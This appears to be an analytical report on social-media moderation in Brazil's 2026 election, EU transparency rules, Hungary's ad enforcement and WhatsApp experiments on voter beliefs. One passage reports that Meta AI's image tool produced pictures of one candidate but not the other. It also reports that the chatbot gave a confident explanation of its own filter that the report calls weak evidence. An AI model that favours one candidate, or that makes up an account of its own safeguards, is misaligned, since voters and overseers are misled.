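- Platforms must write compliance plans with deadlines and measurable indicators.

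The first provision belongs to the rules on paid promotion, according to Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*. On their reading, it gives ordinary users no new right to an explanation or an appeal when an unpaid post disappears. They welcome the provision as a first step but call it very restricted. Ordinary users made most of the complaints seven months later.

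The standard of technical proof may also exclude honest posts. A voter who sees a voting machine freeze and pays to promote a post about it will seldom have a technical report. If the post implies that the machines are unreliable, a cautious platform might remove it. The voter can go to court, but must then show that the post was lawful.

Boselli and colleagues see a similar risk in a provision on AI fakes. The provision lets a judge require the person behind the content to show that it is lawful when manipulation is hard to prove. Campaigns could use this against authentic recordings, because someone who films on a phone usually has no record to prove they did not use AI.

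Another article allows platforms to delete whole profiles only if they are fake or automated, and requires a court case with a right of defence before a judge orders a removal. Read literally, this would stop Meta from deleting a real activist's account on its own initiative during the campaign. Meta could answer that the article covers breaches of election law, not breaches of its own terms of service.

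The rules exempt messages that people exchange by consent in private or in restricted groups. This exemption covers most of WhatsApp, where researchers ran an experiment on what Brazilians believed before the 2022 election. Applying the rules to those messages would be hard without reading private conversations.

Boselli and colleagues worried that platforms would not have to publish their compliance plans. X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) is public, however, so outsiders can at least compare X's promises with its conduct.

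### From the first complaint to the court's order

Brazil held the first round of its presidential election on October 4, 2026. Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator and the former president's son, won about 47% of the vote and Lula about 45%, so the two went to a runoff on October 25.

Before the first round, Meta blocked advertisements from the official account of Lula's Workers' Party campaign, according to *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil’s Runoff Presidential Election* (Dias, 2026). Dias is a participant in the dispute as director of CTRL+Z, a Brazilian non-profit that has collected complaints against Meta.

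On October 10, Lula's campaign publicly accused Meta of interfering in the election (AFP's *Brazil's Lula accuses Meta of election interference*) and complained to the electoral court. The campaign alleged that Meta was holding back Lula's posts and said that Bolsonaro's videos had received 2.6 times as many views as Lula's, although Bolsonaro had fewer followers. ABC News' *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (2026) dates the complaint to October 15. This may refer to a second filing, because the campaign also challenged Meta's image tool in court that week.

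Federal prosecutors opened an inquiry into Meta and X on October 14 and gave the companies up to five days to explain whether restrictions came from their algorithms or from court orders, according to RedeTV!'s *MPF abre apuração sobre moderação de conteúdo da Meta e X* (2026). This was the right question because outsiders cannot easily tell a post removed by court order from one that a classifier removed by mistake.

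The electoral court acted almost as fast. By early on October 16, Europa Press' *La Justicia electoral de Brasil ordena a Meta dar el mismo trato* (2026) had reported that the court had ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally. A majority of the judges backed the order that day, according to Morales' *Brazil Court Backs Equal Treatment by Meta* (2026). By then, six days had passed since the campaign's first complaint, and nine remained before the vote.

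Judges can easily order a platform to treat candidates equally, but equal treatment is hard to define. If one candidate's supporters post more threats, a platform that applies its rules evenly will remove more of their posts. If one candidate makes more popular videos, an even-handed ranking system will show them to more people. Equal numbers of removals or views would therefore be weak evidence of equal treatment, though judges can check whether Meta applies the same rule to both campaigns.

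### Meta AI's pictures of the candidates

The image tool was easier to check because anyone could test it. When users in Brazil asked Meta AI for a picture or T-shirt design with "Flávio" and "22", his party's ballot number, it produced one with Bolsonaro's likeness, but it refused when they asked for the same with Lula. Dias reports that many Brazilians repeated the test with different wording, and that the tool made pictures of Lula for users abroad or on a virtual private network. This suggests a block that applied only in Brazil.

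A columnist for the news site UOL asked Meta AI to explain. It answered that its safety system had blocked one request and allowed the other, and that this violated a principle of electoral law. People shared the answer as a confession, but it is weak evidence because a chatbot can produce a plausible account of a filter without any record of what the filter did.

An innocent explanation fits fairly well. "Lula" is a distinctive name that belongs to the sitting president, whereas "Flávio" is a common first name. If Meta's filter blocked a list of politicians' names, it could have caught "Lula" and missed "Flávio", and the image model could then have used the number 22 to identify which Flávio the user meant. Someone who knew Brazilian ballot numbers and tried both candidates would have found the fault in minutes.

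Meta said within hours of the story spreading that it would block pictures for both combinations of name and number. But according to Dias, the tool kept making pictures of Bolsonaro with little prompting, and not of Lula. The March rules forbid AI services to favour a candidate directly or indirectly, and they don't mention intent, so even an accidental difference in how the tool treats candidates could break them, particularly once Meta knew about it.

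### Meta's reply

Meta denied political bias, manipulation and intentional interference. In a statement to The New York Times, it complained that "minor technical issues are being spun into a political narrative". Its more specific answers appear in Morales (2026), in *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias*:

- About 70% of the measures on Lula's accounts followed court orders.
- An outage stopped advertising for an hour.
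- A fault affected the number of views shown on videos.

The first answer matters most, because it means that judges ordered most of the restrictions on Lula's own accounts. Meta imposed the remaining 30% or so for other reasons, but without the total number of measures, that could mean three restrictions or 300. Judging fairness would also require the same percentage for Bolsonaro's accounts.

Meta said that the view-count fault was worldwide. If it affected only the displayed numbers, it may not have reduced the reach of Lula's videos, and part of the 2.6-to-1 gap could be a counting error. Dias, however, describes it as a glitch that undermined the videos' performance. Meta's delivery records, which log how often the system placed each video in someone's feed, would show which account is right.

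On October 19, the campaign told the court that Meta was ignoring the order (Fonseca, *Lula Campaign Says Meta Defies Court Order*, 2026), and hundreds of people protested outside the company's São Paulo office. Meta had 24 hours to prove it had complied or face a fine of about R$1 million a day (Jornal de Brasília, *Meta diz que cumpriu ordens do TSE para tratamento igualitário*, 2026).

Meta replied on October 20 that it had put all the required measures in place. If its software blocked or limited a presidential campaign's advertising account, a person would now review the decision within two hours. ABC News also reports that Meta said the court's restrictions did not affect unpaid ("organic") posts. The two-hour review is a good remedy for the two campaigns, but it does not help a student or a union branch whose account disappears in the same week.

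### What 1,100 complaints can show

CTRL+Z launched a survey after the first round and had collected more than 1,100 reports by October 15. Users described blocked accounts, lost features and sudden drops in reach. More than 90% of these users supported Lula.

That percentage can't establish bias, because people chose whether to take part. Suppose, with invented figures, that Meta wrongly restricted 10,000 supporters of each candidate. If 10% of the Lula supporters heard about the survey and answered it, but only 1% of the Bolsonaro supporters did, CTRL+Z would receive 1,100 reports, about 91% of them from Lula supporters, even though Meta had treated both groups alike. A gap this large is plausible, since Lula's campaign was telling its supporters that Meta was censoring them. Users also can't easily tell whether a post's reach dropped because Meta restricted it or because few people found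 it interesting.

The individual cases are stronger evidence, but of error rather than bias. Some activists' posts were apparently classified as child sexual abuse material or terrorism. Oliveira (2026), in *Ministério Público encurrala Meta para barrar bloqueios e restrições nas eleições*, recalls an earlier report by the news agency Agência Pública that groups supporting Lula had been accused of terrorism. If those descriptions are accurate, the removals were wrong even if Bolsonaro's supporters faced just as many.

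These mistakes aren't clear evidence of weak Portuguese-language software either, because Meta made a similar mistake that month with the political Instagram account it suspended in the United States. Meta has been handing more of its review to automated systems, which might explain errors in both countries, but outsiders can't tell which system made a given decision.

Meta could test for bias with its own data. It could take random samples of accounts that had shared each candidate's official posts, have reviewers judge every restriction on those accounts without knowing whom the user supported, and compare how often the restrictions were wrong for each side. Comparing the number of restrictions would not be enough, because one side's supporters might break the rules more often.

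### The prosecutors' lawsuit

Lula's government joined the complainants. On October 17, Fontes (2026) reported in *Governo aciona MPF contra Meta e propõe multa de R$ 500 mil* that the Justice Ministry had asked federal prosecutors to seek an audit of Meta's algorithms and to have unjustified restrictions reversed before the runoff. The audit was a sensible request, but the ministry making it answered to one of the candidates.

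The prosecutors sued Meta on October 21. *MPF pede à Justiça que Meta restaure contas suspensas durante período eleitoral* (Nery, 2026) reports that they based their claim on more than 1,000 cases of disproportionate moderation on Meta's platforms. They asked for human review of the decisions and, according to *MPF entra com ação para Meta não barrar perfis de estudantes, jornalistas* (Maia, 2026), an injunction to restore the accounts immediately. The prosecutors may have relied on many of the same reports as CTRL+Z, so the two totals may not be independent evidence.

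The prosecutors proposed a fine of R$500,000 for each account that Meta failed to restore, and according to Observador's *Brasil* (2026), it could apply every day. Failing to restore two accounts would then cost Meta as much as breaching the equal-treatment order. With fines that large four days before a vote, Meta's safest course would be to restore every account on the list, including any it had banned for good reason. In 2022, by contrast, the court's hourly fines had pushed platforms to remove whatever a judge named. Human review is the part of the prosecutors' request that could reduce both wrongful restorations and wrongful removals.

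### The runoff and its aftermath

Lula won on October 25 with 51.79% of the valid votes to Flavio Bolsonaro's 48.21%, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). His victory doesn't show whether Meta's conduct hurt him, since he might have won by more without it, or whether Meta was trying to help Bolsonaro. Neither the equal-treatment order nor the prosecutors' lawsuit is a finding of deliberate bias, and determining whether there was any would require Meta's records.

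In his victory speech, Lula said that Brazil had defeated foreign interference carried out through digital platforms and that the platforms needed stronger regulation. He may be right about regulation, but a president who has just accused a company of working against him should not decide alone what content it may remove.

Bolsonaro refused to recognise the result and called for it to be annulled. PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reports chaos at some polling places after officials decided at the last minute to extend voting by two hours. The extension left platforms with a harder problem than the invented fraud claims of 2022. It did happen, and voters are entitled to criticise it, but a claim that officials used the extra two hours to add votes for Lula needs evidence. Many posts will fall somewhere in between, and even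 a reviewer with perfect Portuguese will have to decide which the writer meant.

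## The European Union as a comparison

Researchers have found many failures in the European Union similar to those in Myanmar and Kenya, including hate speech left up in Slovak and Polish and a banned advertising campaign in Hungarian. This suggests that platforms' neglect of poorer countries is not the only cause. But European users get faster answers to their complaints and can take them to an outside body. Platforms also publish far more data about the EU, because EU law requires it.

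### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's main law on the subject is the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They must:

- publish, twice a year, how many people review content in each official EU language and an indicator of how accurate automated moderation is in each;
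- send a statement of reasons to a public database when they restrict a user's content or account;
- assess every year how their services might spread illegal content or harm free expression, reduce those risks and undergo an independent audit;
- cooperate in good faith when a user takes a dispute to a certified outside body;
- keep a public library of advertisements and give researchers access to data.

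The European Commission enforces these duties on the largest platforms and has fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million. Few countries in the Global South require anything similar. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* lists a monthly English-language report for India and reports under Brazil's election rules, but none for Myanmar, Ethiopia, Kenya, South Africa or Bangladesh.

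The European data have faults of their own. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked what eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025, the first period under a standard template, and found problems with all eight. X sent almost nothing to the database for the first 56 days, and its median entry arrived 31 days after the decision. YouTube reported 47 million users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. The database also covers only restrictions, so it omits hateful posts that platforms leave up.

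The risk assessments and audits don't fill that gap. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that these documents measure companies against the risks named in the law and don't address whether users are safe.

### Three reviewers for Latvian

Meta (2025) published reviewer numbers for Facebook and Instagram combined for January to June 2025. The table compares them with the number of Facebook users in the countries where people mainly speak each language. The last column shows the share of automated Facebook post removals that Meta later reversed.

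| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users | Users per reviewer | Automated removals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 635 | 37.1 million (Germany and Austria) | 58,000 | 18.5% |
| Slovak | 69 | 3.3 million | 48,000 | 9.8% |
| Hungarian | 56 | 7.1 million | 127,000 | 14.3% |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 367,000 | 10.2% |
| Estonian | 3 | under 1 million | under 333,000 | 6.4% |
| Maltese | 1 | under 1 million | under 1 million | 24.7% |

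Irish had no reviewers, although nearly all Irish speakers also use English. Latvian had three, which was fewer per user than Myanmar had in June 2018, when Facebook's contractor employed one for every 300,000 users there. The comparison is rough because many people in Latvia post in Russian and the three reviewers also covered Instagram. About 4,600 other reviewers worldwide handled material such as nudity in any language.

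The Latvian figure suggests that a language can have very few reviewers even when it is spoken in a fairly rich country with a strong regulator. But Latvia's small population partly explains the low number. Myanmar had about 18 million Facebook users in 2018, easily enough to justify a larger team.

Meta had 2,154 reviewers for Portuguese, more than three times as many as for German, though Portugal has only 7.8 million Facebook users. Meta says its Portuguese and Spanish teams work globally, so many of these reviewers probably handle Brazilian posts too. A European law has therefore given outsiders some information about Meta's staffing for Brazil. Outsiders also know that Meta had one reviewer for Maltese, but they don't know how many it had for Bengali or Amharic.

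The reversal rates are harder to interpret. Estonian's low rate might mean that the software makes fewer mistakes in Estonian than in German. It might equally mean that fewer Estonians appeal, or that three reviewers can't catch many of the software's errors. Meta calls the measure approximate, since some errors are never corrected and some restored posts did break a rule. The measure also covers only wrongful removals, so software that removed almost nothing could have a low rate.

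Meta and TikTok have since reported smaller teams. Social Media Today reports that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in its March report to about 5,900 in its report on the first half of 2026, and that TikTok had 3,738 EU moderators in the same period, down from the 6,354 it announced in October 2024. Euronews (2024) found that TikTok's earlier, larger team had only six moderators for Estonian and none for Maltese or Irish.

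### Complaints to the platforms

The clearest advantage for European users is speed. In the first half of 2025, Facebook and Instagram took a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints from EU users who disagreed with the outcome of their reports. In Myanmar, Facebook took a median of 6.5 days to decide Human Rights Myanmar's appeals, more than 170 times as long. The European figure covers complaints of every kind, and software may settle many almost immediately. Still, Meta should explain why Human Rights Myanmar's appeals typically took nearly a week when it can answer most European complaints within an hour.

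Facebook answered complaints faster in the EU but upheld a smaller share of them. People in the EU filed 1.94 million complaints after Facebook rejected their reports about posts, and it removed content in about 10% of cases. Human Rights Myanmar won 13 of its 89 appeals, or 15%. This difference doesn't show that Facebook treats Burmese users more fairly, because the group had checked each post against a legal test, while ordinary users often report posts that break no rule.

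Europeans have also had trouble reporting posts. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta made it too hard to report illegal content and challenge decisions. Meta then agreed to put its reporting tool within two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The Commission made this promise binding on November 30, 2026, and gave Meta four months to carry it out. By contrast, the Rohingya plaintiffs never got a ruling on their complaint about an English-only reporting form.

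### Appeals Centre Europe

A European user whose appeal is rejected by a platform can go to a certified dispute body for free. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. Its staff judge whether a platform followed its own rules. They accept content in most EU languages, but users must fill in the complaint form in one of seven languages, which do not include Latvian.

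Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the centre received more than 24,000 disputes. In 1,433 of them, its staff reviewed a platform's decision to leave up content that someone had reported as hate speech. They disagreed with the platform in 1,006 cases, or 70%. The disagreement rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube.

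The centre also found wrongful removals. It overturned 52% of the nearly 600 removals it could examine, including 35 of 77 removals for hate speech. These figures exclude 7,378 default decisions, in which the platform didn't supply the content and the user won automatically. Most of those decisions concerned suspended accounts. Including the default decisions would raise the centre's overall overturn rate from 59% to 88%, even though nobody had examined what the users posted.

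The 70% covers only decisions that users chose to dispute, so it does not measure the platforms' general error rate. Suppose a platform leaves up 100,000 reported posts and is wrong about 5,000 of them (these figures are invented). If users dispute 700 of the mistakes and 300 of the correct decisions, the centre will overturn 70% of the disputed decisions, although the platform was wrong only 5% of the time. A platform that was wrong half the time could have the same 70% overturned if users disputed different shares of its mistakes and correct decisions.

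Three groups that work against hate speech or on how the media cover minorities supplied more than 1,000 of the centre's roughly 2,100 cases about content left up, so the caseload was far from random. One of the three, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases, most of which concerned posts in Slovak. Another organisation sent the centre hundreds of racist Instagram comments after a single football match, and the centre ruled against Meta in all 20 it had examined. Differences between platforms may therefore reflect which posts these groups collected. Davies goes too far in *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* by concluding from the figures that platforms are "systematically failing" to enforce their hate speech rules.

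The cases show that platforms left up at least 1,006 items that, in the view of outside reviewers, broke the platforms' own rules. The Slovak cases are especially informative because Meta had more reviewers per Facebook user for Slovak than for German. Reviewers can only assess posts that are sent to them, and the centre reports that most of digiQ's examples were either missed by software or never assessed by the platforms.

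Users who win a case often see no change, because the decisions aren't binding. Of the roughly 1,000 decisions the centre had issued to the three groups, it knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. Meta reports a higher rate for Facebook, saying it carried out 32% of the decisions it received from all dispute bodies in the first half of 2025. The centre also takes 65 days on average to decide a case, so someone who complains about a false post at the start of a six-week election campaign will probably get the answer after the vote.

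### Hungary's April 2026 election

In Hungary, moderators recognised forbidden advertisements but didn't stop the campaign behind them. *The Enforcement Gap*, by Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, describes a Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ("dog adventures") that ran 121 political advertisements between February 20 and April 10, 2026, after Meta had banned political advertising in the EU. The advertisements promoted only five AI-generated videos.

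Meta classified all 121 advertisements as political and took many of them down. The page's operators then uploaded the same video as a new advertisement. In 96% of the observed cases, they did so on the day the old one ended or the next day. At one point, 17 advertisements for a single video were running. The campaign ran almost continuously for 50 days.

Meta had already identified the advertisements as political, so poor Hungarian-language software can't explain why it failed to stop new copies. It could have stopped the next one simply by comparing the video with one it had just removed, or by suspending the page. As with the Myanmar army's pages in 2017, Meta was looking at items individually and missed the evidence in how they were connected.

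Meta still did better than the other two companies the researchers studied. It usually responded within a day, and within one or two hours on election day. Google sent no written reply and removed none of the 15 advertisements the researchers reported, although their content was nearly identical to material Meta had taken down. TikTok found no violations in a network of 105 accounts that appeared to be working together. It closed the case quickly without an explanation, so the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had investigated.

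These results don't provide a failure rate either, because the researchers were looking for manipulation and reported different material to each company. Meta's advertisement library doesn't show whether Meta removed an advertisement or it expired, so it's impossible to reconstruct every decision. But the 121 advertisements are public evidence that a platform can repeatedly break its own ban under one of the world's stricter laws.

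The researchers want the Commission to investigate whether the companies met their duty to assess and reduce risks. Kenya's cohesion commission had no comparable option in 2022.

### Access to data in Brazil, Britain and the EU

Researchers could study the Hungarian campaign because Meta publishes advertisements. Ordinary posts have been harder to study since 2024, when Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to follow public content on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, keeps the data in a controlled environment and limits what researchers can extract. X has ended free academic access and charges high prices for data. In a survey cited in NetLab UFRJ's *Transparency and Information Integrity*, over 60% of researchers reported barriers to the data they needed.

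NetLab, the Brazilian research laboratory, measured these restrictions with the University of Cambridge. The researchers assessed 15 platforms in Brazil, the United Kingdom and the EU between October and December 2025 and checked the results in early 2026, according to The Living Library's *Data Not Found*. They scored access to users' posts and to advertisements separately in each place, from 0 (not available) to 100. A platform scores well if outsiders can freely search and download complete, well-documented data. Scores of 1–20 count as "Negligible", 21–40 as "Minimal", 41–60 as "Deficient", 61–80 as "Limited" and 81–100 as "Meaningful".

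Brazil had the lowest scores overall and the EU often had the highest, with Britain closer to the EU. But NetLab UFRJ's *Executive Summary* records serious gaps everywhere:

- Only YouTube and Bluesky reached "Meaningful" for users' posts, and they did so in all three places.
- Meta's access to posts on Facebook and Instagram was "Negligible" in all three.
- X offered a library of advertisements only in the EU, and searches of it returned nothing.
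- WhatsApp, Discord and Kwai, a video app popular in Brazil, offered no useful access anywhere.

Meta's advertising library was rated "Meaningful" in Britain but only "Deficient" in Brazil. Santini, Leal and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Data Access Regimes in Social Media*, explain that researchers in Brazil can download data in bulk only for advertisements that the advertiser has labelled as political or social. They must browse all the others one at a time. An advertiser who wants to avoid scrutiny can leave off the label, as Amnesty's researchers did with their test advertisements in 2026.

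Stricter laws don't always give researchers more data. When the EU introduced tougher rules for political advertising, Meta stopped accepting political ads there and deleted past ones from its ad library. It also switched off bulk downloads in the ad library's EU web interface, so in this respect researchers are better off in Britain. In October 2025 the Commission accused Meta and TikTok of making researchers follow burdensome procedures to get public data, according to The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025). Meta denied breaking the law.

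The index reflects the needs of NetLab's staff, who want to download data and analyse it on their own computers. Meta's controlled library therefore gets almost no credit, although an approved researcher can still learn a good deal from it. The comparison between countries is more reliable than the labels because the researchers applied the same criteria in all three places.

### Why nobody can compare failure rates

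Researchers would need to know how much hate speech was posted in two regions, and how much of it platforms removed, to compare how often platforms miss it. Public European data include the removals but not the total. Outsiders have neither figure for Myanmar, where Meta publishes no separate enforcement data.

Unequal access to data also distorts simple counts of failures. Suppose 1,000 forbidden advertisements run in Britain and 1,000 in Brazil (the figures here are invented). Researchers who can download the whole British ad library might find 600, while those browsing the Brazilian one by hand might find 50. Britain would appear to have 12 times as many. Limited access can also make a platform look worse, because researchers with little data tend to search for the worst examples instead of taking a random sample.

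A fair comparison would start with random samples of posts that people saw in, for example, Slovak, Portuguese and Amharic. Fluent readers who know the local politics would judge every post by the same rules, without knowing what the platform had decided. Meta could do this now. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request unpublished data, which might be enough for the Slovak sample. Brazil has no equivalent law, and researchers working on Amharic would need Meta's permission.

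## WhatsApp experiments on what voters believe

Even a complete count of the false posts that platforms missed would not show whether those posts changed an election. Gondwe (2025), in *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa’s 2024 Elections*, studied 22,384 messages from 47 political WhatsApp groups during the 2024 campaign and found AI-generated fakes among them. The messages do not show whether anyone voted differently after reading them.

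A voter who distrusts electronic voting machines is more likely to join groups where others distrust them too, and will see more rumours there. Comparing people who saw false claims with people who didn't therefore can't show whether the rumours caused the distrust or the distrust led voters to the rumours. In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by chance who sees less of the material, so the two groups should be alike on average at the start. A difference that appears later probably comes from the change in exposure.

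Effects on votes are hard to study even with experiments, because a shift too small for most experiments to detect can decide an election. Lula would have lost Brazil's 2022 runoff if one voter in a hundred had switched from him to Bolsonaro. An experiment with two equal groups would need about 78,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point. The main WhatsApp experiments had between about 700 and 3,000 people, and their main results concern beliefs and opinions.

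### Three weeks without pictures or videos in Brazil

Nearly everyone in Brazil already used WhatsApp, so researchers could only test its effects by getting people to use it less. Earlier experiments had paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts, but Brazilians also use WhatsApp to run businesses and pay bills, so people willing to give it up entirely would not be typical voters. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, asked people to give up only images, video and audio, the formats that carry most viral rumours on the app.

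The team began recruiting on September 8, 2022, through Facebook advertisements aimed at Brazilian adults. *The effects of WhatsApp on exposure to misinformation and political attitudes* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023), an early presentation of the study, reports that the team invited 1,135 people, of whom 773 enrolled and 732 completed the study.

Starting on September 15, participants turned off automatic downloads, so that they would have to tap a picture or video to see it, and agreed not to tap any. One randomly chosen group did this for three weeks, ending three days after the first round of voting. The control group did it for only three days. Participants sent weekly screenshots of WhatsApp's storage data so the researchers could check whether they were still downloading media.

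After the vote, participants read eight headlines, including four true ones and four rumours that fact-checkers had debunked. One of the rumours was that a vote for president would not count if the voter left the other offices blank. Participants said whether they had seen each headline before and whether they thought it was true.

People who had avoided media for three weeks recalled 0.38 standard deviations fewer of the false rumours. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary.) If the standard deviation was one rumour, they recalled about 0.4 fewer rumours out of four. Assuming two equal groups, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.24 to 0.52 standard deviations, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

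Participants knew what they had given up, so some may have reported seeing fewer rumours because they expected to have missed them. But this expectation would not easily explain why their recall of true headlines fell much less than their recall of rumours.

The group that avoided media was no better at judging whether the headlines were true. It also did not differ from the control group in well-being or political polarisation, which the researchers measured partly by asking how people felt about the other candidate's voters. The researchers acknowledged that they could not detect small or moderate effects on attitudes. By the same rough calculation, a study of this size would miss an effect smaller than about 0.14 standard deviations more than half the time. The results make a large short-term effect on beliefs unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

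The average may also hide opposite effects in different groups. People who had been getting political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who rarely got any became worse. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, so the finding needs to be tested again. If it is replicated, a measure aimed at people who often get political content could do more good than one that affects everyone.

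### Why seeing fewer rumours may not change beliefs

Many people may doubt a rumour when they see it, and others may believe it because it fits what they already think. In both cases, avoiding the rumour for three weeks would do little to change what they believe. For example, a Bolsonaro supporter who had heard for years that the voting machines were open to fraud would believe it without seeing another video in September.

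The researchers asked everyone about the same headlines, including people who had never seen them. A participant who first read in the survey that incomplete ballots don't count might well have found it plausible, and the researchers would have recorded a wrong answer. But that person could not have acted on the rumour on election day, because they hadn't heard it. The survey tested how well people judge a claim they are shown, rather than how many false beliefs they held when they voted. Keeping a false voting instruction away from people could therefore still protect their votes, even if it doesn't make them better at spotting falsehoods.

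### The larger experiment in 2024

Some of the same researchers repeated the experiment in three countries, with more participants and for four weeks instead of three. *Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025) gives the sample sizes.

| Country | Election in 2024 | Enrolled | Final sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | General | 678 | 653 |
| South Africa | General | 820 | 742 |
| Brazil | Municipal | 928 | 825 |
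| Total | | 2,426 | 2,220 |

The team again recruited participants through Meta's advertisements. It asked some to avoid multimedia and others to limit their time on the app. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* gives the limit as 10 minutes a day, but Ventura and Tucker give it as five. Each version had a control group that changed its behaviour for only three days.

In *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura 2024), all participants could earn $15 for completing surveys and sending weekly screenshots. Those assigned to the full four weeks got another $45 if they kept to the limits. This large difference in pay might have led more of the control group to drop out, but the researchers found no evidence that dropout differed between groups.

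Participants who cut back saw less misinformation and fewer uncivil political discussions, but they also kept up less well with political news. As in 2022, they did not get better at telling true headlines from false ones, and their political attitudes did not shift. This time they reported feeling better, particularly if they spent more time offline. The larger sample makes the finding on attitudes more convincing than in 2022, but the estimate is still too imprecise to rule out an effect that could decide a close election.

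One early result is more directly relevant to hate speech. In October 2024, before the team had finished the Brazilian part, Ventura reported no effect on most measures of polarisation, with an exception for "identity-based prejudice" in India. The later summary of all three countries does not mention this exception. When researchers test many outcomes in several countries, one or two will often differ by chance, so this result alone can't establish that WhatsApp affects prejudice.

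A bigger study could help settle the question. *Deactivation Experiment*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes a plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries reduce their social media use for two weeks. The main outcomes include attitudes between social groups.

### Joining a party's groups in Tamil Nadu

An experiment in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu instead added political messages. Before the state election of April 2021, Carney (2023), in *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*, recruited 3,056 users through Facebook advertisements and offered them a link to a WhatsApp group run by one of the two leading parties, chosen at random. By one estimate, one in six Indian WhatsApp users has taken part in a political group on the app.

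About half of those who reached the link clicked it. Carney randomly sent them to the party's real group, a copy with only the messages from party officials, or no group at all. About four weeks later, 83% of the participants answered a final survey.

Members of the real groups scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on a quiz about true and false headlines (95% interval 0.03 to 0.31), mainly because they were more confident in true headlines about the party whose group they had joined. They were not clearly better at rejecting rumours. But there was no sign that they believed more of them, even though neither WhatsApp nor the party's administrators moderated what members posted.

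The groups did change some opinions. Among people who started in the political middle, ratings of the assigned party relative to its rival rose by 0.20 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.36). Dislike of the other side's supporters did not increase. This shows that a few weeks of messages can affect political preferences, so the lack of change in the other experiments should not be taken as a general rule.

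The copied groups that carried only party officials' messages had no significant effect on knowledge or preferences. In a typical real group, officials wrote roughly seven of the 113 messages a day, and ordinary members wrote the rest. A regulator that checked only parties' official messages would therefore miss most of what members read, and probably the part that influenced them.

Tamil Nadu may be an unusually favourable setting. In VoxDev's *How does social media influence democracy?* (2022), Carney notes that the state's two main parties grew out of a similar political movement, so their supporters' discussions may be less divisive than elsewhere. The result might be quite different in groups that spread the claims about Muslims that are common at rallies in northern India.

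### What these experiments can't measure

None of the experiments tested content moderation. Participants who avoided all pictures and videos missed true news and family photographs along with the rumours, whereas a good moderator would remove only what broke the rules. Better moderation might therefore reduce exposure to falsehoods without making people less informed, but nobody can infer its effect on beliefs from these results.

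The experiments also changed the habits of scattered individuals rather than whole communities. A participant in São Paulo who didn't open a video could still hear about it from a colleague, which would narrow the difference between the groups. If a rumour reached nobody in a town, nobody there would discuss it, and local politicians might stop repeating it. Researchers would have to randomly assign whole towns and follow them for much longer than a month to measure these effects.

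Violence is harder still to study. In India, mobs have killed people after false rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. Suppose such a rumour leads one person in 10,000 to join an attack (an invented figure). An experiment with 2,220 people would probably include no such person, and its average results would show no effect even if the rumour led to deaths. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) write in *WhatsApp increases users’ exposure to false rumors*, another presentation of the 2022 study, that their results do not rule out that malicious people use the app to organise. The lack of change in voters' attitudes is therefore not evidence against the claims that Facebook contributed to the attacks on the Rohingya or the killing of Meareg Amare.

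Researchers can't ethically test whether incitement leads to violence by sending it to people, but they could look for events that cut some districts off from a platform for unrelated reasons, such as a damaged cable, and compare attacks there with attacks in similar districts that stayed connected. Government shutdowns are less useful for this because officials often order them when they expect violence. Any outage also stops warnings and calls for help, so researchers would need more evidence to separate the effect of hateful posts from the effect of losing contact.

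### Slowing messages that the company can't read

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, which means that the sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipients' phones can unscramble it. The company can't read the messages it delivers, so its classifiers and reviewers can't check them in any language. The main exception is when a recipient reports a message, because the recipient's phone can then send the company a readable copy. Members of a group that enjoys a hateful joke are unlikely to report it. The information that WhatsApp can give police investigators does not include messages either, according to Meta's *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil*.

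The company can still limit how messages spread. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) lists limits on forwarding, labels on frequently forwarded messages, and caps on group size. The company can apply these measures by counting forwards or members, without reading the messages.

A limit on forwarding slows a rumour because each round of forwarding multiplies the number of chats it reaches. Suppose, with invented figures, that everyone who receives a rumour forwards it to as many people as the app allows, and nobody receives it twice. The fourth round reaches 160,000 people if the limit is 20, but only 625 if the limit is five. With the lower limit, the rumour needs eight rounds to pass 160,000. If rounds are six hours apart, that delays it by about a day, which could give election officials time to deny it before people vote.

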